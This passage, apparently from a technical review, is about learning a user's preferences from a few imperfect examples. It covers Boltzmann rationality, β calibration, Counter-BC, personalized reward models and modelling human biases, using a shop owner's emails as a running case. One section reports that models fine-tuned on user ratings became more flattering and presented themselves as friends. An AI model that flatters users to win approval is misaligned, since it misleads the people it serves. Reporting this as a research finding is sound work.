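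A strong enough prior could change the conclusion. In the two-option version at β = 2, the prior would have to favour "wants it in" over "wants it out" by a factor of e^8, roughly 3,000 to 1, to make them equally likely after four omissions. Such a prior might come from other shopkeepers' emails. Alternatively, the learner could add the hypothesis that the owner habitually forgets.

### Choosing β

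The emails alone do not determine β, because the formula contains only the product of β and the reward. An owner with β = 2 who values politeness at 1 behaves exactly like one with β = 0.5 who values it at 4. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes the same ambiguity in games between competing players. Many researchers set β to 1. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), estimating it requires a calibration task, in which the researchers already know what the person is trying to achieve.

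Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues tested such calibration in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), using a simulated world of coloured tiles where the reward depends on which colours a traveller crosses. They gave each simulated person four known reward functions and collected five examples for each function. They estimated β from these examples, then used it to infer an unknown reward function from five new ones. When the simulated people were very unreliable, this worked much better than assuming β = 1 and almost as well as knowing the true β.

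Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven real people, who gave demonstrations through a deliberately slippery control interface. Fitting β again worked better than using the default value, but it made little difference when participants only had to choose the better of two routes, which they did almost perfectly. A person's β can therefore vary with the task, and an estimate from one kind of feedback may not suit another.

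Calibration is awkward in a few-shot setting because it can take more examples than the user gave in the first place. Ghosal and colleagues used 20 calibration examples to interpret five demonstrations. The shop owner would have to write replies for an imaginary shop with stated rules, and few people who supplied four old emails to save time would agree to that. Ghosal and colleagues chose this procedure for its simplicity and leave open how to estimate β in practice.

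If a learner has to guess β, a low guess is usually safer than a high one. Ghosal and colleagues prove that when a person makes a suboptimal choice, the probability of that choice under the person's true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. This happened to the polite owner in the bottom row of the table. If the person makes no mistakes, the true reward function remains among the best-fitting ones whatever β the learner assumes.

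In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) tested wrong values of β with 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations in small grid worlds. With little data, their method worked best when β was set for a less reliable demonstrator than the real one. This is the closest evidence to the shop owner's case, although moving around a grid is very different from writing emails.

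The guess for the user's rationality, β, can also be too low. At β = 0, every reward function fits the demonstrations equally well, so the guarantee for perfect demonstrators is empty. In an experiment in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), regret (the value lost, as measured by the true reward function) was lowest at an intermediate assumed rationality. When the assumed rationality was too low, the learner learned nothing from its observations.

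Another option is to fix the scale of the reward and infer β along with the reward. *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for users who choose between pairs of outputs. Its model fixes the scale by requiring the weights of the different reward measures to add up to 1, and it starts from a prior over 1/β. In simulations where users followed the model, intervals meant to contain the true weights (multiplied by β) 90% of the time did so 88.9% of the time after ten comparisons and 89.2% after 25. So a learner can estimate its uncertainty fairly accurately after only ten choices, if the user's mistakes are random.

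The same approach would not show the learner that the owner wants the deadline included, because an owner who omits it every time looks like someone who never slips. If the learner assumes the owner wants the deadline left out and fits β to the four omissions, the best fit is infinite. A habitual mistake therefore pushes the estimate of β towards the high values that do the most damage.

Fitting β sometimes helps even when mistakes are not random. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted and also paid too much attention to extreme events. Average regret, scaled so that 0 is a perfect result and 1 is no better than acting at random, was 0.37 with β = 1, 0.11 with the fitted β, and 0.05 for a learner that knew the exact biases. However, fitting β did not help with simulated optimists, who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. Adjusting β can make the learner trust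 the demonstrations less, but it can't represent the direction of their errors.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes using a lower β for comparisons that are more likely to reflect a bias, so that they count for less. If the learner used β = 0.5 for the rude email and β = 2 for the other six, the probability that the owner prefers polite replies would rise from 88% to 96%. To choose these values, the learner would need to know that the owner wrote the rude email at the end of a long day.

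### Correcting the demonstrations

The Boltzmann model leaves the demonstrations as they are and adjusts how much to infer from them. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (Sagheb and Losey, 2025) instead lets the learner revise the demonstrations. Its method, Counter-BC, is for robots that learn movements from people. It assumes that all the demonstrations convey one underlying policy, and that the person's errors make this policy look more complicated than it is.

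For each recorded action a in situation s, Counter-BC considers a set C of actions within a distance Δ of it, any of which the person might have meant. It then trains the robot's policy π to reduce this loss, summed over all the recorded actions:

−Σ π̂(a′|s) · log π(a′|s), for all a′ in C

Here π̂ is the robot's own policy, rescaled so that the probabilities inside C add up to 1. The loss is low when the policy confidently picks any single action in C. Neural networks tend to produce similar actions in similar situations, so in practice the policy settles on actions that also suit the neighbouring examples. If a person usually hits a puck in the middle and once hits it slightly off-centre, the robot can learn to hit it in the middle every time.

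At Δ = 0, the method is ordinary copying. If Δ is very large, the robot can satisfy the loss by confidently doing almost anything, including making the same movement in every situation. Sagheb and Losey recommend values between 0.2 and 0.5 when the largest action has size 1, with higher values for less skilled teachers. Like β, Δ is an assumption the designer has to make about how badly the person errs.

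Sagheb and Losey asked 20 people to play air hockey by steering a robot arm with a joystick, then trained the robot on between 10 and 160 seconds of their pooled play. The robot hit the puck significantly more often when trained with Counter-BC than with ordinary copying or two other methods for imperfect demonstrations. Counter-BC also scored 10%, 21% and 39% higher than ordinary copying on three other tasks with human demonstrations. In a car-racing game the improvement was 2,370%, presumably because the car barely moved under ordinary copying.

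The shop owner's rude email is a different sort of error from a slightly misplaced stroke. Sagheb and Losey came closest to testing an error like the email when they used simulated teachers who usually acted perfectly but sometimes made a random error. In that test, a method that favours the most common behaviour sometimes did better than Counter-BC, which makes sense when most of the examples are right.

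The artificial errors in these experiments were also all centred on the correct action, so they tended to cancel out. But if a teacher always hit the puck too far to the left, the simplest explanation of the data would be a policy of hitting it to the left. The missing deadline is a consistent error too. Even if C included replies that mention it, a policy that never mentions it would fit all the emails and be simpler than one that sometimes does.

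Applying Counter-BC to emails would also require a measure of which replies are close to each other. Sagheb and Losey say the method suits actions described by a few continuous numbers, where similar numbers mean similar movements. Replies that differ by only one word can have opposite meanings, such as "We refund returns after 30 days" and "We refuse returns after 30 days."

Each air hockey player contributed about two minutes of play, and the robot learned from samples of the combined data. That worked because the players all wanted to hit the puck. If the demonstrators had different goals, Sagheb and Losey expect that Counter-BC would probably learn only one of them.

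## What data from other users adds and what it hides

The learner in the calculations above gave every hypothesis the same prior probability. With only five emails, that choice can decide the outcome, because most questions about the owner's preferences come up in no more than two of them.

Other users are the obvious source of a better prior. An assistant that has already served thousands of shopkeepers can start from what they tend to want and use the five emails to work out how this owner differs. Most such methods learn from users' comparisons between pairs of replies and produce a personalized reward model, which can score the same reply differently for different users. These comparisons can contain slips and biases, just as the emails can.

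### Describing a user with a few numbers

One approach assumes that users differ only in how much weight they give to a few shared considerations. User i's reward function is then

r_i(x,y) = w_i1 · φ_1(x,y) + … + w_iK · φ_K(x,y)

The learner fits the K functions φ to the pooled data and uses the same functions for everybody, so only the weights w are personal. If φ_1 measures warmth and φ_2 measures completeness, an owner with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 cares more about warmth. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses LoRe, a method of this type that fits the functions and weights together to make everyone's recorded choices as probable as possible under the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. Five comparisons are far too few to train a neural network, but they may be enough to estimate one person's weights on warmth and completeness.

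Variational preference learning (VPL) instead learns to infer a description of the user from examples. According to *P-GenRM* (2026), VPL represents the user as a hidden variable z, estimates z from a few comparisons, and then scores replies given z. Training on many users teaches the model which preferences tend to go together, so a user's choice about one topic can change the model's predictions about another.

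### Learning where to start

In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) keep the shared functions but also learn a new user's starting weights. Their method, Meta Reward Modeling (MRM), repeatedly simulates the arrival of a new user during training.

The program picks a user and splits that user's comparisons into a small support set (10%) and a larger query set (90%). It begins with a common set of weights, w_0, and takes one step that makes the choices in the support set more probable:

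w_i = w_0 − α∇L_i(w_0)

Here L_i is the prediction loss on the support set and α is the step size. The program then tests the adjusted weights on the query set and changes both w_0 and the shared functions to improve the result. After training on many users, one small step from w_0 usually improves the predictions. For a new user, MRM takes one or a few such steps. MRM has no explicit prior, but keeping the weights close to w_0 acts like one.

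Without adjustment, this procedure would mostly serve typical users. *PAFO* (2026) notes that a reward model trained on mixed data tends to learn the majority's preferences. MRM therefore gives extra weight in training to users whose choices it predicts badly. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that such users may have either unusual preferences or inconsistent feedback. The loss does not distinguish between the two, so careless users get extra weight as well as unusual ones.

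Cai and colleagues tested MRM on PRISM, a dataset of ratings that 1,500 people from 75 countries gave to chatbot replies in 2023. The users they kept had about six conversations each, and half of these were available for training. For new users, a general-purpose reward model picked the preferred reply 59.5% of the time. Further training on everyone's pooled comparisons raised this to 64.2%, and MRM, starting from the same general-purpose model, reached 64.9%. Other people's data added almost five percentage points, while adapting to the individual added less than one. When the researchers removed the learned starting point and fitted each user's weights independently, accuracy was 63.1%, lower than that of the pooled model, which isn't personalized.

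The number of examples affected every method. Accuracy on new users rose steadily as they supplied more comparisons, and MRM was the most accurate throughout. LoRe improved noticeably only once it had more examples, whereas VPL did better with few.

For the worst-served tenth of new PRISM users, MRM's accuracy was 37.9%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. A model will do badly on some users by chance when each has only a few test comparisons, so the low figure does not by itself show that these people have unusual preferences that the model gets backwards. If everyone had ten comparisons, a model that was right 65% of the time for every user would still score about 37% on its worst tenth.

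A later test is less favourable to MRM. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) evaluated several methods on Chatbot Arena, where real users compare chatbot answers, with 12 labelled comparisons for each new user. The table gives the percentage of new users' choices that each method predicted correctly.

| Method | PRISM, from Cai and colleagues | Chatbot Arena, from Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
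| General-purpose reward model | 59.5 | 76.9 |
| Pooled training, no personalization | 64.2 | 78.1 |
| VPL | 64.0 | 61.9 |
| LoRe | 63.1 | 78.4 |
| MRM | 64.9 | 77.2 |
| PerSPL | not tested | 81.0 |

VPL did poorly on Chatbot Arena, but the comparison is unfair because its released code runs on GPT-2, a much older and smaller model. Pooled training, LoRe and MRM differ there by no more than the variation between runs. PerSPL did best by adding unlabelled replies. It uses the user's own comparisons to predict which of these replies the user would like, then trains on its most confident predictions. A mistake among the 12 comparisons could presumably affect many of these predictions.

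### How users must differ

Shared functions help a new user only if earlier users' choices revealed them. If every earlier shopkeeper gave equal weight to warmth and completeness, their choices reveal the sum φ_1 + φ_2 but not each function separately. An owner who wants complete but cool replies needs φ_2 on its own, and no amount of data from those shopkeepers can supply it. If half of them had cared only about warmth, the learner could work out both functions by subtraction.

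In general, the earlier users' weight vectors must span all K dimensions. To check this, we make a K × K table for each user containing the product of every pair of their weights, including each weight with itself, and then average the tables across users. The determinant of the average table must be nonzero. The determinant is 0 when every shopkeeper has weights (1, 1), and 0.25 when half have (1, 1) and half have (1, 0).

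There is a theorem about this condition for a fixed group of users who keep coming back. The learner shows a user some replies, sees which one the user picks, refits its model and bases the next replies on its current best estimate. The theorem makes four assumptions:

- Every user's reward function has the shared form given above.
- Choices follow the Boltzmann formula.
- The functions and weights stay within fixed bounds.
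- Each user's best reply beats the next best by at least a fixed margin.

The group counts as diverse if any error in the shared functions that would change some user's best reply also detectably changes some user's choices. If the group is diverse, the total regret of the learner's top recommendations stays below a fixed limit, however long the learner runs. Without diversity, total regret grows at least logarithmically with the number of rounds for any learner that never rules out a reply.

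The theorem's claim that diversity is necessary is weaker than it sounds, because a group that meets the assumptions is always diverse in the theorem's sense. The case of growing regret therefore never arises. An error that affects nobody's choices leaves everybody's ranking of replies unchanged, so it can't change anyone's best reply. The fixed bounds and the margin extend this to errors that are very hard to detect. But this reasoning covers only people who are already in the data. The next shop owner may have a combination of weights that nobody had before, and then the spread of earlier users' weights matters.

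The theorem also assumes that people err only at random. If they share a bias, the learner will recover the reward function that their biased choices imply.

### The same arithmetic for a slip and a rare preference

Suppose one of the owner's five emails answers a customer whose parcel arrived damaged. The owner offers a refund but does not apologise. Data from other shopkeepers suggest that 95% want to apologise in this situation and 5% do not, perhaps because an insurer told them never to admit fault. As before, β is 2 and owners do what they want 88% of the time.

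The prior odds are 19 to 1 that the owner wants an apology. The email reduces these odds by a factor of e², or 7.4, to about 2.6 to 1. The learner therefore assigns a 72% probability to the owner having forgotten, so the assistant apologises to the next customer. The email and the calculation are the same whether the owner forgot or was following the insurer's advice. In the first case the prior keeps the learner from copying a mistake, and in the second it overrides a real preference.

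The table applies this to 1,000 shopkeepers who have each answered one such complaint, and shows how many would get an assistant that does the opposite of what they want.

| Learner | 950 who want to apologise | 50 who do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the single email | 113 | 6 | 119 |
| Also uses the prior | 0 | 50 | 50 |

The prior cuts the number of errors by more than half, but all the remaining errors are about the shopkeepers with the unusual preference, for whom the error rate rises from 12% to 100%. This would look like a clear improvement on a benchmark that reports average accuracy.

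A second email without an apology would be enough to reverse the learner's conclusion, raising the probability that the owner does not want one to 74%. But if only one email in five concerns a complaint, the owner would need to supply about ten emails to include two complaints. With β = 0.5, the learner would need six complaints, or about 30 emails.

Real users sometimes disagree this sharply. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026) examines how researchers choose between research proposals. A starting point learned from the population predicted their choices well, and adapting to each researcher gave only a modest gain. Yet two of the researchers made opposite choices on the same pairs of proposals, so any single prediction for one of those pairs is wrong for one of them.

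### Individual tuning with 530 real people

Predicting choices is easier than producing replies that people like. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 of the original PRISM participants back after two years to talk to four models without knowing which was which. One was the standard Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The researchers had fine-tuned a second copy on everyone's 2023 ratings together, and a third on the same ratings with a learned code for each participant, which the system inserts before that participant's prompts. The fourth model received a written description of the participant in its prompt.

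Participants preferred the individually tuned model's first reply in 31.8% of trials, the pooled model's in 28.5%, the standard model's in 22.0% and the prompted model's in 17.7%. After full conversations, they rated the individually tuned model 5.8 points above the standard one on a 100-point scale, and the pooled model 4.3 points above it. About three quarters of the improvement came from training on everybody's ratings. The remaining 1.5-point difference between individual and pooled tuning was statistically significant, but the difference was not significant when participants ranked the models.

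The PRISM participants gave an average of about 46 ratings each, spread over five conversations. A user with fewer than ten examples might gain even less from individual tuning, although a whole email contains more information than a rating. Kirk and colleagues also suggest that pooled tuning did so well because a prompt reveals something about the person who wrote it, so a model can learn which answers suit people who ask a certain kind of question without knowing who they are. If participants returned to the same topics in the same style, the pooled model was already partly personalized.

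The poor result for written descriptions may not apply to better models. The prompted model gave the shortest replies, which explains much of its disadvantage. Kirk and colleagues also expect prompting to work better with frontier models.

### Mistakes that most users make

Pooling cancels out errors that differ from user to user. When most users make the same error, the pooled data contain it too.

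In the example of the missing return deadline, the prior had to favour "wants it in" by about 3,000 to 1 to offset the owner's four omissions. Data from other shopkeepers could hardly produce a prior that strong, even if they never forgot the deadline. If a learner starts with no idea how common the preference is and then sees data from 1,000 shopkeepers who all want the deadline included, the odds that the next one does too are about 1,000 to 1. Now suppose that most shops use the same web platform, whose standard template lacks the sentence, and that 900 of the 1,000 shopkeepers always leave it out. A learner that assumes mistakes are random concludes that about 900 of them want it left out. Its prior then favours the wrong answer by 9 to 1 before it has read any of the owner's emails.

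In LoRe, the damage can be permanent. Its weights are never negative, so each user's reward function is a weighted average of the shared functions. If every shared function scores a reply lower for mentioning the deadline, every weighted average does too. An owner who noticed the omission and corrected the assistant a hundred times would still get a reward function that penalises mentioning the deadline, unless the shared functions changed.

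Kirk and colleagues found a pattern of this kind in real preferences. Participants tended to choose longer replies, and each extra 100 characters in a first reply multiplied the odds of choosing it by 1.57. They also gave higher ratings to models whose replies flattered them or presented the model as a friend, even after the researchers allowed for length. The fine-tuned models had more of both traits than the others, by 0.50 and 0.63 points on ten-point scales.

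Whether liking flattery counts as a mistake depends on what participants would want after careful thought, which the experiment did not measure. They may enjoy being flattered, but if they would later regret it, ratings from more people like them would not correct the problem. Fine-tuning also made replies more specific, the trait most strongly linked to higher ratings, and few people would object to that. Ratings alone are not enough to determine which of these traits the learner should keep.

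### Simulated users are too alike

Many tests of personalization, including the main tests of CIPHER and PROSE, use language models in place of real users. Kirk and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, based on that person's demographic details and descriptions of their values and preferences. The simulated users produced the same overall ranking of the four models as the real participants, but matched individual choices poorly. When a simulated user held its own conversations, it picked the same favourite as the real person in 32.3% of trials, compared with 25% for guessing. Even when GPT-4o was given the person's actual conversations, it matched their choice only 40.1% of the time.

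The real participants were not fully consistent either. They gave their highest rating to the model they ranked first in only 68.8% of trials, although both judgements were about the same conversations. Much of what looks like individual taste in such data may therefore be noise. That would make a population prior more useful, but it would also make it harder to tell a rare preference from a mistake.

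Simulated users made different errors from real ones. They ranked the model in the first position best 44.9% of the time and the model in the last position best 7.2% of the time, even though the order was random. For people, the figures were 24.1% and 28.6%. Simulated users also wrote polished, wordy messages, while people wrote informal fragments with grammatical errors, and the simulated conversations varied much less between users. A prior learned from simulated users would have too little variety and too few ordinary human slips to represent real users.

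Simulation can also make personalization look more effective than it is. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, LoRe beat pooled training by 5.0 percentage points for new users on PersonalLLM, a benchmark whose simulated users are random mixtures of a few fixed tastes. This is the structure LoRe assumes. Its lead was 0.3 points with the real users of Chatbot Arena.

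## Systematic mistakes and models of how people err

In the calculations so far, the learner inferred that the shop owner wanted to leave out the deadline because he regularly did so, and its behavioural model, f, allowed only for random mistakes. The learner can consider that the owner wants customers to know about the deadline but keeps forgetting to mention it only if f includes forgetting.

### An owner who forgets

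Suppose the owner wants the deadline in every reply but, four times out of five, does not think of it at all. The rest of the time, the owner follows the Boltzmann formula with β = 2 and so still leaves the deadline out with probability 0.12. The overall probability of an omission is

0.8 + 0.2 × 0.12 = 0.824

The probability of four omissions is then 0.824⁴, or about 0.46, for an owner who wants the deadline in, and still 0.60 for one who wants it out. When the model included only random mistakes, the four replies gave odds of exp(8), or about 2,981 to 1, for "wants it out" over "wants it in". Adding forgetfulness to the model reduces the odds to about 1.3 to 1. If owners who want the deadline out are just as forgetful, they omit it even more reliably, and the odds are about 2 to 1.

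The result depends on how often the learner assumes the owner forgets.

| Assumed rate of forgetting | Probability of four omissions if the owner wants the deadline in | Odds of "wants it out" against "wants it in" |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0002 | 2,981 to 1 |
| 20% | 0.008 | 79 to 1 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 6 to 1 |
| 80% | 0.46 | 1.3 to 1 |
| 95% | 0.84 | 0.7 to 1 |

In the bottom row, the omissions are weak evidence that the owner wants the deadline included, because someone who wants it but nearly always forgets leaves it out more often than someone who means to leave it out but includes it by mistake 12% of the time.

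The learner does not need the exact rate. If it treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely and averages over them, the odds are about 2.7 to 1. Most of the improvement comes from modeling the right kind of mistake.

The learner is no longer confidently wrong, but it now learns very little from the emails. At a forgetting rate of 80%, each further omission multiplies the odds that the shopkeeper is deliberately hiding the deadline by only 1.07, down from 7.4, so the prior determines the conclusion. If twice as many shopkeepers forget the deadline as deliberately hide it, the learner should favour including it by about 1.5 to 1.

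A reply that mentioned the deadline would shift the odds about as much as six omissions, but in the opposite direction. A learner that lowered β for every email about returns would treat mentions and omissions as equally weak evidence. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* similarly objects that methods that discount a whole situation because people tend to err in it also discount the answers that avoided the error.

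However, a learner that treated every omission as possible forgetfulness would also be unsure whether the user meant to leave out the opening hours and the courier's name. It therefore needs some reason to think that people forget deadlines in particular.

### Temptation and false beliefs

Unlike forgetting, which affects a single choice, some biases affect plans with several steps. A short-sighted planner ignores everything beyond the next few steps. A hyperbolic discounter looks further ahead but overweights the near future, valuing a reward d steps away at 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures impatience. Such a person may take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. On day 30, they switch and take the $100.

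Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built hyperbolic discounting and false beliefs into Bayesian inference about rewards. In one example, Alice sets off for a vegetarian cafe but eats at a donut shop on the way, even though an identical donut shop was closer to her starting point. Neither a simple preference for donuts nor a simple preference for the cafe explains what she did.

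Hyperbolic discounting explains why Alice sets out for the cafe but stops at a donut shop on the way. It divides the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the number of steps to the reward and k sets how steeply she discounts. Suppose k is 1, a donut is worth 10 and a meal at the cafe is worth 18. The nearest donut shop is five steps away in another direction, the one on Alice's route is six steps away, and the cafe is eight. At the start, the nearest donut has a discounted value of 10/6, or about 1.7, and the cafe 18/9, or 2, so Alice heads for the cafe. When she is one step from the second donut shop, the cafe is three steps away. The donut is now worth 10/2, or 5, and the cafe 18/4, or 4.5, so she goes into the donut shop.

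With these distances, Alice takes the same walk whenever the cafe is worth between 15 and 20. Below 15, she would have gone straight to the nearest donut shop, and above 20 she would have resisted the donut. So a learner that accounts for the bias infers that Alice prefers the cafe, even though she ate a donut, and can roughly estimate how strongly she prefers it.

Evans and colleagues' learner is not told in advance which bias a person has. It computes a joint posterior over the person's rewards, their beliefs, how steeply they discount delayed rewards (k), how randomly they choose, and whether they foresee their own impatience. Someone who takes a longer route to a cafe may have foreseen that a donut shop on the shorter route would tempt them, or may have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing it had closed. To allow for the second explanation, the model calculates the value of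 each action from what the person believes, even when the belief is false.

The same approach covers the shop owner's possible false belief that the receipts show the deadline. An owner who believes this sees no reason to repeat the deadline, and so behaves exactly like an owner who doesn't care whether customers know it. But the two owners would react very differently if they learned that the receipts are blank.

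In another example, a person eats at the donut shop twice and at the cafe once. Evans and colleagues' model gave a probability of 0.59 that this person prefers the cafe, because temptation explains the two donuts and the detour. A model without temptation inferred a preference for donuts and treated the cafe visit as noise. When 50 people judged the same three walks, 54% thought the person preferred the cafe. That is close to the model's figure, but the margin of error was 7 points, so the judges may have been evenly split.

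Two other experiments compared explanations of Alice's behaviour. After seeing earlier walks that suggested a liking for the cafe, people rated temptation as the best explanation. Without that background, both the model and a second group of people favoured false beliefs or an ordinary preference over temptation. Agreement with human judges shows that the model's inferences are natural, but not that they are right, because the walkers were invented and had no real preferences to check the inferences against.

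### When a known bias helps

Simulations avoid this problem because the researchers choose the true reward. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated eight kinds of bias, each as a change to the Bellman equation, which defines good planning:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′|s,a) · [ r(s,a,s′) + γV(s′) ]

The value V of a situation s is the average result of taking the best action a, counting the immediate reward r and the value of the next situation s′. P is the probability of each next situation, and γ sets how much the future counts.

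| Part of the equation | What the biased person does |
|---|---|
| Choosing the best action (max) | Chooses better actions more often, but not always (Boltzmann) |
| Probabilities (P) | Misjudges how predictable outcomes are, or expects good or bad outcomes too often |
| Reward (r) | Responds less and less to larger gains and losses, and may weigh losses more heavily |
| Adding up rewards | Judges a plan by its best moment instead of its total |
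| The future (γ) | Is short-sighted, in one of three ways, including hyperbolic discounting |

In small random worlds with 64 possible reward functions, Chan and colleagues told the learner the demonstrator's bias and showed it up to 30 actions. For every bias except the distorted view of gains and losses, some strength of the bias made behaviour more informative than perfect planning, and this advantage grew with more data. Other strengths, especially extreme ones, made inference worse. Chan and colleagues had expected perfect planners to be the easiest to learn from.

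A driving simulation shows why a bias can help a learner infer a person's reward function. The learner had to work out which of four reward functions a driver had, which differed in how much the driver cared about speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way whatever their reward, so the learner gave the right answer a probability of about 25%, no better than a guess. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared a lot about speed, which raised the learner's probability for the right answer to about 50%.

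So a bias is informative if the mistakes it causes depend on what the person wants. The shop owner's forgetfulness removes information instead, because the owner writes the same email whether or not they want to include the deadline.

Even random errors can reveal how much a person values something. A shop owner who never made mistakes would always send the polite reply, whether they valued politeness a little or a lot. At β = 2, an owner who values politeness at 1 is polite 88% of the time, and one who values it at 2 is polite 98% of the time. Chan and colleagues prove that in some cases a Boltzmann-rational person's policy reveals the reward completely, while the policy of a person who never makes mistakes reveals nothing. But the proof assumes that the learner sees the policy itself, meaning the exact probability of each action, and seven emails are too few to distinguish 88% from 98%.

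When Chan and colleagues' learner wrongly treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational, it sometimes drew worse conclusions than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. In one grid world, a short-sighted person walked to a nearby reward because they could not see a better one further off. From this, the learner concluded that the distant reward was not much better.

The shop owner's four omissions of the deadline likewise lowered the probability of "wants it in" from one third to almost zero. If the owner was forgetful, the learner would have done better without reading the emails.

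An approximate model of the bias often avoided most of this loss. In many of the simulations, a learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. A learner that mistook one form of short-sightedness for another also did better. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives conditions under which a small error in f causes only a small error in the inferred reward.

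### Learning the bias from examples

Nobody has a full list of human biases, so it would be useful to learn f from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and predicts what the person will do. Once the network had learned how the person plans, they held it fixed and adjusted the reward until the predictions matched the person's behaviour on a new map.

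Shah and colleagues had to add assumptions because behaviour alone does not determine both f and the reward. Both versions of their method assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. One version also required tasks in which the person's goals were already known. The other assumed that people are close to optimal. It first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

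They tested both on 12 simulated people with various biases, using 8,000 demonstrations for each. The table shows how much of the maximum reward a perfect planner collected when it pursued the inferred reward function.

| How the learner modelled the person | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed optimal | 67.0% |
| Assumed Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Learned from tasks with known goals | 89.5% |
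| Learned, starting from a perfect planner | 86.4% |
| Learned, with no such start | 2.6% |

Learning the bias beat both standard assumptions on average when the learner had the starting point, but without it the learner did little better than if it had learned nothing.

The network also did worse than exact planning when the simulated person was optimal. An exact planner recovered enough of the reward function to reach 98.1%, compared with about 87% for the learned planners. Although the exact planner assumed a perfect person, it scored above 96% for four of the five simulated people who were biased but not noisy. In these grids, a biased person often still reached the best square, and the learner mostly needed to know which square that was. But the exact planner scored only 8.7% for a person who was noisy (Boltzmann-rational) and otherwise unbiased. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for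 the foreseeable future, learners would need a middle ground between learning biases from scratch and building in known ones.

No user will supply 8,000 demonstrations, so an assistant would have to learn f from other people or other tasks. Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans the same way across tasks, which they consider a strong assumption. It might not hold for the shop owner, who may forget deadlines but never prices.

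There is some evidence that personal tendencies carry over from one task to another. *Cross-Centaur* (Asano, Suganuma and colleagues, 2026) recorded 591 people making decisions about gambles, delayed rewards, sharing money and other matters, and trained a language model to predict a person's choices in one task from their choices in another. Even when the two tasks were of different types, the model's prediction error was 4% to 10% lower than that of Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments that do not follow people from task to task. The improvement depended on giving the model the same person's choices rather than someone else's. But each task supplied an average of about 70 decisions per person rather than a few, and the model predicts choices without separating what people want from how they err.

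People also change as they gain experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies someone who sees the results of their actions and gradually improves. If the learner knows only that the person's average regret shrinks towards zero, it can do well by assuming that their latest choice is the best one, but it cannot reliably tell how much better that choice is than the others. If the person's choices instead settle into the Boltzmann pattern, the learner can recover the sizes of the rewards from how often the person picks each action. These guarantees concern long sequences of choices, and they would not help with an owner who has no reason to improve because they never hear from customers who missed the deadline.

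Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, take the kind of middle course Shah and colleagues recommended. Their model estimates preferences together with the strength of five faults: discounting the future, planning only one step ahead, choosing imprecisely, repeating the previous action, and occasionally acting without regard to value. Two of these could apply to the shop owner, who may be repeating an old template or not thinking about the deadline.

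Abels and colleagues tested the model on language model agents playing games about shared resources. They had told each agent what to care about, such as its own payoff or the environment, so they could compare the inferred preferences with the intended ones. The two broadly matched, although the inferred weights varied between games and between language models. The model also predicted new choices better when it allowed for the faults than when it assumed optimal planning. However, language models probably do not err as people do, so the test gives better evidence about the method than about human users.

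### What language models know about human error

An assistant needs general knowledge about people to suspect forgetfulness about deadlines in particular, because the four emails alone don't suggest it. A language model might supply that hypothesis, since it was trained on a great deal of text about human mistakes. Researchers have tested whether models can predict, imitate and diagnose these mistakes.

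In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked models from 2024 to predict people's choices in 9,831 problems about gambles. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated 0.94 with always picking the gamble with the highest average payoff, while people's actual choices correlated only 0.48. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its predictions came closer to what people chose.

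The models made the same assumption when inferring people's preferences from their choices. When GPT-4o was shown which bundle of sweets someone had picked, its inferences about that person's tastes had a correlation of 0.95 with those of a rational model. The correlation with human judges' inferences was even higher, at 0.97, because people also tend to assume that others choose rationally. This is a reason to be cautious about using human judgement as the standard, as Evans and colleagues did. An assistant that made the same assumption would treat the owner's omissions as intentional.

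More recent models share this weakness to different degrees, and newer models are not always better than older ones. Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, had 1,648 people make decisions while talking to a chatbot. Some first had a simple conversation and others a demanding one. Participants favoured whichever option the chatbot presented as the existing arrangement, and the wording of the options also influenced their choices. In some cases the demanding conversation made these biases stronger. Language models that were shown the conversations reproduced the pattern, and the GPT-4 family did so more accurately than GPT-5.

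Whether a language model errs as people do also depends on the kind of error. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave language models experiments that economists and psychologists had designed to reveal human biases. Larger and more advanced models answered more like people when the questions were about preferences, but often gave the rational answer when they were about beliefs. An assistant that tried to understand the shop owner by imagining itself in the owner's place might therefore fail to reproduce a false belief about receipts.

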